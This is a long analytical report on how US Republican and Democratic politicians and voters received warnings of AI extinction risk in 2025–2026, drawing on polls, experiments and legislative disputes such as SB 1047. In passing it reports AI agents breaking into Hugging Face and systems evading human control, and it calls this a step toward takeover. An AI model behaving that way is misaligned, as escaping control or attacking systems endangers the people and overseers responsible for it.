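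### Experiments that vary the messenger

Measuring a messenger effect requires giving randomly chosen groups the same message from different sources. Several recent studies come close to this design, but none of those below tests an extinction warning attributed to Musk or Hinton.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, used roughly the design needed to answer this question. In a representative US survey, they randomly varied both the content of messages about AI and their source, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. People have stronger political associations with racial bias than with extinction, so the source could easily have a different effect on how they receive warnings of extinction.

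The clearest recent test of discounting is an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). Participants discussed an economic misconception they held with a chatbot that tried to correct it. All of them had to say which party they were closer to, even if only slightly. The chatbot was less persuasive to a randomly chosen group who had first read a warning that it favoured the party they opposed. This supports the idea that people discount a source they think is on the other side. But the result may not carry over to warnings about AI, because the experiment tested corrections of economic misconceptions and a chatbot has no record of public quarrels like Musk's.

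Verasight (2026) polled 1,690 adults in June about a proposal to transfer stock in AI companies to the public, and 48% of Republicans supported it even when the question linked it to Bernie Sanders. Sanders's name therefore doesn't make an AI proposal unacceptable to Republicans. But an unpopular sponsor may do less harm to a proposal that would give people a share of the profits than to a warning that requires them to believe something frightening.

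In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They showed voters statements about AI without naming the speakers.

| Speaker, not named to respondents | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
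| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral duty, not a risk to fear | 32% |

YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* similarly reports that 83% agreed with a statement by the pope, shown without his name, that AI cannot know what love or friendship means. These results show how popular the ideas are when respondents don't know who expressed them. If Toscano and Stone had named the speakers to a random half of their sample, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of knowing the speaker. Naming Hawley might have reduced agreement among Democrats, and naming Altman might have reduced it in both parties.

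Comparing Musk and Hinton directly as sources of a warning is difficult because they signed different ones. Musk signed the pause letter but not the CAIS statement on extinction risk, and Hinton did the reverse. But a researcher could truthfully attribute the same estimate of the risk to either man. In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20% and said he probably agreed with Hinton.

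One group would read that "a prominent figure in technology" gave the estimate. Other groups would read the same sentence with Musk's or Hinton's name, or with Bannon and Rice named together if the statement was one they had really endorsed. Beforehand, the researcher would ask respondents about their party, their attention to politics and whether they recognized each name. Afterwards, respondents would first say how likely they thought extinction was within 50 years, then whether they thought the speaker was sincere and whether AI development should slow down. In *Uncertain Signals* (2025), Ruofan Ma and Ethan Miles randomly varied which positions the parties took on a hypothetical trade agreement. An AI study could likewise vary whether respondents learned that a party leader disagreed with the warning.

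The sample would have to be large. Suppose Musk's name raised belief among Republicans by 5 points and lowered it among Democrats by 5, a difference of 10 points between the two effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with about half of each group believing the warning, the researcher would need approximately:

n = (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 784 people in each group

Testing whether Musk's name affects Democrats and Republicans differently would take about 3,100 people, with each party split into a group that sees his name and a group that doesn't. A sample that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the parties in the name's effect, at the usual 95% standard for significance. Adding Hinton would raise the total to about 4,700. An ordinary poll of 1,000 adults would probably miss even a 10-point difference.

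## How do Republican leaders and Republican voters differ?

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, while about half of Republican voters are at least somewhat concerned that it will. Most Republican voters also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Some Republican senators and many state officials in the party want rules that Trump opposes, though few give extinction as the reason.

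### Trump's reply to the call for a slowdown

Trump rejected the fear of extinction on Thursday 10 September 2026, as he was leaving Dallas, according to Stanciuc. This was before the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay that Saturday, and Altman and Musk agreed with it the same day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would wait until at least 2027 to sell shares to the public because of safety concerns.

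On Sunday, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but he thought "negative forces", which he did not identify, were predicting things that wouldn't happen.

On Monday Trump went further, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) also quotes the post, which alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The same day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in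 Los Angeles. Garekar reports that Trump called the warnings a hoax and told the audience that robots "are not going to be taking over the world".

Trump denied that AI systems would escape human control, but not that AI could be dangerous. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The government had used some of that power in June to restrict Anthropic's newest models because of cybersecurity fears, so he evidently accepts that a model can be too risky to release. He wants to decide that himself, without a new law telling him when to act.

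His emphasis had changed since he was a candidate. In February 2024 he called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, but his example was a fake video in which he appeared to advertise a product. He was worried about people using AI to deceive others, so his later remarks about robots don't directly contradict that warning.

Vice President JD Vance sounded more open to legislation. Just before Trump's post on Monday, he told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be by consensus between Congress and the administration. In November Trump still favoured voluntary safeguards and self-policing by companies, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

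### Other Republicans who oppose a slowdown

Trump and Johnson both said they opposed a slowdown mainly because the United States would lose its lead over China. Johnson also doubted that Congress knew what to do. In a television interview on 13 September, he said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but he didn't want members to rush into rules they did not yet understand (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). He proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

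Two days later, Johnson told a press conference that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His doubts about Congress would apply even if the danger were real, but relying on the companies would then be harder to defend, because Amodei had just said that competition makes it difficult for any of them to slow down alone.

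David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, left open the possibility that the danger was real. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote to the AI executives. He would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but he suspected them of seeking regulatory capture. A Republican who found him convincing could still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe.

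Many Republicans in Congress were suspicious in the same way. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes lawmakers who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they took the warnings for a money grab. Someone who holds both views can dismiss a warning from Amodei without considering whether AI systems might escape control.

Republican leaders in the Senate were more willing to legislate. The majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Ted Cruz of Texas was helping with it but questioned whether the parties could agree. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, did not expect a vote soon. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, objected to Trump's use of the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to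 begin a "kind of Manhattan Project" to regulate itself, after which Congress could turn some of the industry's rules into law.

AI did not seem urgent to most Republican senators. Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, they met for their regular policy lunch, and several said the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

### Republicans who take catastrophic risk seriously

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent Republican in Congress who takes loss of control seriously. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that an independent federal body license advanced AI models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test such models and assess how likely they were to cause serious incidents, including loss of control. A year later Hawley was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". Solender (2026) reports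 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that he and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

Hawley tried not to present his bill as an attack on Trump. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". But Trump had said that no further controls were necessary, so the two still disagreed. By October Hawley's campaign was exposing a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Loss of control is only one of Hawley's reasons for wanting to regulate AI. He also argues that it hurts workers and enriches a small elite.

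Other Republicans have sponsored bills with Democrats. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu of California want the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. This power would be useful mainly if a company lost control of its model or refused to switch it off. Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would require large developers to publish plans that cover catastrophic risk. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which is why some AI safety campaigners oppose it.

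At least one Republican candidate changed position because of Amodei's essay. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up. Michigan is a swing state, so Rogers may also have been thinking of voters who dislike AI. Still, less than two months before an election, he took a position that Trump had dismissed, presumably expecting Republican voters to forgive him.

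More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is roughly one in twenty of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, though the reporters may not have asked most of the others. "AI's risks" could also mean cyberattacks or job losses, so these lawmakers don't necessarily all believe that AI could cause extinction.

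Mitt Romney, then a senator from Utah, concentrated on misuse. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, one of them a fellow Republican, published a framework for "extreme" AI risks. They listed biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and proposed requiring a federal licence to release the largest models. The licensing body would have checked only for safeguards against those four threats, so a model that had them might have passed even if people could not control it. The senators introduced a related bill that December, but it had not received a vote when Romney retired from the Senate a few weeks later. Republicans who raised extreme risks in 2026 were more likely than he had been to mention loss of control.

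Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025 and was still demanding stricter oversight in September 2026. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) describes Bannon and Sanders making similar demands, and both spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Bannon's objections are broader than a fear of extinction, and he would have reasons to oppose superintelligence even if it were proven to obey its makers. For years his programme, *War Room*, has attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and he also blames technology billionaires for the loss of American jobs.

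Republican state officials had other reasons for resisting Trump. In 2025, House Republicans tried to ban states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the plan, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting to keep it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah had argued against federal pre-emption.

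The governors mostly wanted to protect children, consumers and the powers of their states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, came closer to the subject of catastrophe with a bill to make developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans. The White House told the state in February 2026 that it opposed the bill. The dispute over pre-emption continued into the autumn because neither the Obernolte bill nor any other federal proposal had enough support to pass. Given the governors' motives, opposition to pre-emption is poor evidence that a Republican fears extinction, but it shows that many Republican officials will defy Trump on AI when they have a reason their voters understand.

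### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Republican officials had become much more favourable to regulation before Trump returned to office. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents, with 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

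| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic officials | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republican officials | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Partisan gap | 32 points | 16 points | −16 |

The Republican increase is far larger than chance would explain. The fall in the partisan gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap almost certainly narrowed, though perhaps by much less than half. Different officials answered each year, and those who chose to answer in 2023 may have been more interested in AI.

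Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Both expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Among officials overall, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials could have answered negatively for many reasons, so the 55% does not measure how many feared a catastrophe.

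In 2023 about two-thirds of Republican local officials wanted government to regulate AI, but in 2026 a Republican president and Speaker were telling Congress to leave the companies alone. The survey question's broad wording may explain part of the difference, because an official who wants a state law against fake videos can agree that "AI should be regulated by the government" and still oppose a federal licence for Anthropic. Local officials also raise less money from technology investors and have less to do with national security. Still, the local officials' views in 2023 were closer than Trump's to those of Republican voters in 2026.

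### The distance between Trump and Republican voters

Trump called the danger a hoax, but 48% of Republicans told YouGov that spring that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 60% of Trump voters told Politico in mid-September that they saw at least a moderate risk. Johnson's statement that such fears are "overstated" conflicts less with these answers, because a person can be somewhat concerned and still think Amodei exaggerates.

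Republican voters are further from Trump on what the government should do about AI. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of people who voted for him in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. Some of those who chose broad principles might be satisfied with Trump's voluntary safeguards, so the poll doesn't show that three-quarters of his voters would support Hawley's bill.

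The clearest comparison comes from *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, just after Trump's attack on Amodei. Among Republicans, 73% said their priority for AI was safety and 18% said innovation. Only 28% thought Trump put safety first, while 42% thought he favoured innovation. At least 45% of Republicans therefore wanted safety first but did not say that Trump did. However, "safety" is an appealing word that covers child protection and fraud as well as catastrophe.

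About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). If about 40% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, then at least half of Republicans must have agreed, even in the unlikely case that everyone who disagreed was a Republican.

These differences haven't turned most Republicans against Trump's handling of AI. In the mid-September poll, 40% of them approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure, while 77% approved of his overall performance as president.

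Other polls covered all adults or all voters. In late September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Associated Press reported. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November found 56% disapproval among registered voters. The results are more similar when people who took neither side are excluded.

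| Poll, 2026 | Approve | Disapprove | Disapproval among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, published 14 September | 23% | 57% | 71% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | About 32% | 67% | About 68% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | 26% | 56% | 68% |

AP-NORC's approval figure is an estimate. Only about 1% of respondents skipped its questions on the economy and immigration, so nearly everyone who did not disapprove of Trump on AI must have approved. Republicans' share of that approval can also be estimated roughly. Suppose that adults are 40% Republican, 42% Democratic and 18% neither, and that 5% of Democrats and 20% of the last group approved. Approval among Republicans would then be:

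(0.32 − 0.42 × 0.05 − 0.18 × 0.20) / 0.40 ≈ 66%

This is close to the mid-September poll, in which 69% of Republicans with an opinion approved. When Republicans have to choose, about two-thirds seem to support Trump on AI, but some of them are probably rating Trump rather than his policy. The national figures also suggest this, since AP-NORC (2026) found in the same survey that 69% of adults disapproved of Trump's performance as president, almost the same share as disapproved of him on AI.

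Trump's unpopularity on AI had not given Democrats a clear advantage. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on it. By early October Democrats had a small lead, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and many people trusted neither party or were unsure.

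### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

September 2026 seems a good time to test whether voters take cues from their leaders, because many Republicans had no fixed opinion of Trump's AI policy and he made his position very clear within five days. If they followed him, Republican concern should have fallen, or at least risen less than Democratic concern. A proper test requires a pollster to have asked Republicans the same question shortly before 10 September and again after 14 September. A few of the available polls come close, but none fully meets this standard.

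| Answer counted | Before Trump's remarks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 48% of Republicans, spring | 44% of conservatives, September |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 56% of Republicans, July | More than half of Republicans, late September |
| Favourable view of AI (Navigator Research) | 42% of all Americans, September | 46% of all Americans, 1–5 October |

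Both polls included the same question about the human race, but Republicans and conservatives are different groups. Even if they were the same, a 4-point difference would be too small to mean much.

YouGov and AP-NORC both polled Republicans about the speed of AI, but they asked different questions. In July, YouGov found that 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, in a poll that let people say they were unsure. AP-NORC's later poll shows only that a majority still held a similar view, so the share could have fallen by 5 points or risen by 10, for example.

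Navigator Research did repeat its question, and AI's favourability rose by 4 points during a month of alarming news. If Republicans make up 40% of the public and caused the whole increase, their favourability must have risen by 10 points, which would fit the idea that they followed Trump. But Democrats and independents could have contributed just as much, and Navigator may have conducted its September poll after Trump spoke.

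The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked a question twice, but both rounds came before the episode. In February and March, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* puts the Republican share at 53%, and by the summer it was 58%. Republicans were therefore not turning against regulation before September, even though Trump had opposed it since the start of his term. A third round of the survey would be more useful than any of the comparisons in the table.

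The polls show that most Republicans did not adopt Trump's view within days, though he may have persuaded some of them. In Politico's poll of 13–15 September, taken while his remarks were leading the news, most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Most Republicans put safety first on 15–16 September, and most still thought AI was developing too fast two weeks after the "hoax" call.

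Many of Trump's supporters also disagree with him about data centres. He had promoted them since his first week back in office, yet UMass Poll found that Republicans opposed having one in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even among the strongest supporters of his MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% in favour. However, people who expect noise and higher electricity bills from a data centre have a personal reason to ignore a leader. Trump could have more influence over how they receive warnings of extinction, which they can't check for themselves.

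A pollster who wants to measure that influence has to separate it from the effect of the news. Amodei's warning could have raised Republican concern while Trump's reply lowered it, and the total might not have moved at all. Democrats heard the same news, so one solution is to subtract the change among Democrats from the change among Republicans. The result would still combine Republicans following Trump with Democrats reacting against him, and it would require large samples. AP-NORC's September poll included 669 Republicans and 1,066 Democrats, with margins of error of 4.7 and 4.3 points. For two polls of that size, the margin on the difference between the two changes would be:

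√(2 × (4.7² + 4.3²)) ≈ 9 points

Even two polls as large as AP-NORC's could therefore miss a moderate effect of Trump's words on Republican voters. Interviewing the same people both times would reduce the margin of error, because each person's answer would be compared with their own earlier one. It would also show whether the Republicans who changed their minds were the ones who had heard what Trump said.

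## How have Democratic officials and progressives received the warnings?

Before 2026, most Democratic officials treated AI catastrophe as one risk among many, and some thought it too hypothetical to legislate about. After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, many made loss of control their main argument. Progressives are more willing than other Democrats to halt AI development, but some of the people who most distrust the warnings are also progressives.

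### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

The first organised objection on the left came from researchers who study how AI affects people. The pause letter of March 2023 had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, answered the letter within days. They supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist organization", in a passage quoted by Axbom (2023). Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

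They argue that AI already harms people, for example when police arrest the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, while a machine that escapes human control is imaginary. They also argue that people and companies cause the real harms, so regulators should concentrate on what companies do. In their view, politicians and journalists have limited attention, so any they give to the imaginary machine is taken from today's victims. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, asks for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

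Hardly anyone disputes that AI harms people now. The claim that loss of control is imaginary was much easier to defend in 2023, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though extinction is still a prediction. Researchers have since tested the claim about attention on the public. It could be wrong if frightening warnings bring new people into AI policy who then also work on discrimination.

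A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of attention even if attention is limited. Gebru and her colleagues would object that nobody has a sound basis for the 1%, while the wrongful arrest actually happened. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether rough guesses about unprecedented events should guide policy.

The premise about companies doesn't support either side, because people who distrust these companies may also fear what they will build, as Bernie Sanders later did.

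### Biden, Harris and Lieu in 2023

Representative Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, was an early exception among elected Democrats. He co-sponsored a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, and he signed the CAIS statement.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, and its definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception. It also directed agencies to prevent AI from discriminating in housing, hiring, criminal justice and public benefits. A government can evidently work on both kinds of risk, although the order doesn't show whether agencies had enough staff to do both well. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

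Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris agreed in a London speech that AI-made biological weapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. But she wanted to widen the subject, so she asked whether it isn't "existential" for an elderly man when he loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of very expensive models test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024).

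| Point in dispute | Lofgren | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The bill concentrates on hypothetical dangers and largely ignores discrimination, misinformation and job losses | Biological weapons and huge cyberattacks are tangible dangers, and other bills cover present harms |
| Safety standards | Reliable tests don't yet exist | Drafts exist, and waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law |
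| Emergency shutdown | Nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off | The duty ends once the model leaves the developer's possession |
| Open models | Fear of liability would stop developers from releasing them | Legislators had already amended the bill to meet these concerns |
| Economy | Companies might leave California or withhold models there | People made similar predictions about the state's privacy law, and they proved false |

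Lofgren's first objection to the bill was the distraction argument. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Unlike Gebru and her colleagues, she also worried about slowing the industry.

Wiener didn't defend the extinction framing. He complained that opponents called his supporters "doomers", and said that "Terminator"-style risks were not the bill's focus. He described the bill's emphasis fairly, but it also covered mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human oversight. Wiener may have thought the bill would be easier to pass if people associated it with terrorists and hackers instead of rogue machines.

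Wiener's best reply to the distraction argument was that California's legislature considers bills separately. It had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still moving forward, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions. He added that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 opposed those bills too. The progress of those bills is good evidence that a bill on catastrophic risk doesn't prevent legislators from considering others, though it doesn't show that the others got as much attention.

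KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". According to Fortune (2024), she sided with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who thought it would harm small developers. Eight House Democrats from California, listed in a later letter from House Science Committee Democrats, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes as a rare move. One of them was Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents part of Silicon Valley. In a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he named misinformation, deepfakes and inequality as AI's risks and said the bill would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses.

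Several of these opponents represented districts that depend on the technology industry, which gave them a reason to oppose the bill whatever they thought of the risk. Most Democrats in the state legislature supported the bill. KQED reports that a committee approved it along party lines just before the final Assembly vote.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He also thought the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

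Wiener complained that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be right if a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a law based on size would then burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lofgren praised the veto and said Congress should handle the matter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024), but two years later Congress had still not passed such a law.

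Some progressive groups had backed the bill. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, co-sponsored it with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice. After the veto, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released with *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Olle saw opposing corporate power as a reason to support a law meant to prevent catastrophe.

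Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a new approach. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, the transparency law SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 caused much less conflict among Democrats, probably because it requires less of companies. It doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, and it creates no new liability for catastrophic harm.

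### How Sanders came to argue for a pause

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, first focused on jobs. In October 2025 his committee staff published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The next month he and Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly at Georgetown University about unemployment and the danger that AI could escape human control. Sanders could cite Hinton, an independent scientist, instead of relying on executives he distrusted.

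By August 2026 Sanders was also quoting the executives. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, reminding them that their companies had said they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. Ya Libnan's *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) quotes his demand that they "stop building machines that humans cannot control".

In September Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. His main argument was loss of control. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack at length and quotes the investigator Ajeya Cotra, who felt it was more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover". The essay doesn't mention Hinton, jobs or data centres, and it says only at the end that humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent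 AI* (Walker, 2026) used that line as a summary, so readers who saw only the summary could have taken the proposal for another attack on billionaires.

Sanders also used the executives' statements, which others call hype, as evidence against the companies. He argued that if the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue.

Other well-known progressives give catastrophe a lower priority. In March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York joined Sanders in proposing a moratorium on new data centres, and she had earlier warned that taxpayers might have to bail out AI investors. A moratorium would also slow AI, so people can support one because they fear superintelligence or higher electricity bills. Ocasio-Cortez's best-known arguments concern the costs to communities and taxpayers.

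In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a cyberattack, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. The attack involved misuse of AI, not loss of control. Yann LeCun replied to Murphy that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. The following summer, after visiting Silicon Valley, Murphy wrote that the companies' talk of ethical AI was "just whitewash".

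In August 2026, none of the Democrats thought likely to run for president would support Sanders's pause. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 of them for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, and about half didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, gave the only direct answer, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before going on to talk about energy. But hardly any of the others criticised Sanders, so they may have been unsure whether the idea would become popular.

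### The response to the September warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's essay four days later drew many more Democrats into the debate. Shortly before, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, had described politicians as busy with other matters. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days of Coxon's warning.

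Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not yet decided whether to create a special committee on AI if his party won the House. On 13 September he said that Congress must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But Solender found that many others described AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to hold a majority.

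The table compares what Sanders and some of the most prominent Democrats said and wanted in September. It draws on Sanders's essay; Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*; Colvin (2026), *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*; and Lyman (2026), *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, a hostile article that quotes Harris, Khanna and Barack Obama.

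| Politician | Role of catastrophe in the argument | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Main argument | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Ruben Gallego, senator from Arizona | Main argument | A select committee of Congress |
| Adam Schiff, senator from California | Main argument, supported by Congress's failure to regulate social media | Independent monitors inside every AI company |
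| Abdul El-Sayed, Senate candidate in Michigan | Main argument, with demands about health care and hiring | Halt frontier research and create a regulator |
| Ro Khanna | Main argument | Ban self-improving AI and create a regulator |
| Kamala Harris | Main argument, put in terms of the speed of development | Slow down, set safety standards and seek a treaty with China |
| Jon Ossoff, senator from Georgia | Part of an attack on Trump's competence | Inspectors in the laboratories and a treaty |
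| Barack Obama | One concern alongside jobs, children and sharing the benefits | New laws and regulations |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | Secondary to jobs | A fund for displaced workers, paid for by AI companies |

Khanna's position changed most. In 2024 he opposed a law that mainly required tests and safety plans, and two years later he wanted to ban a line of research. Newsom's position also changed. On 18 September he signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight and "kill switches", though in 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required a way to shut models down.

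Lyman thought it suspicious that leading Democrats had all started warning of the danger in the same week, and suggested that someone had sent out talking points. A simpler explanation is that they were responding to the same news. Their demands also differed too much for a coordinated message. Obama said "we can't stuff AI back in a box," while Sanders wanted to stop building it.

A few Democrats rejected the warning. Solender quotes the senior Democrat on a House committee, who said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Others may have felt the same but, like this member, not said so publicly.

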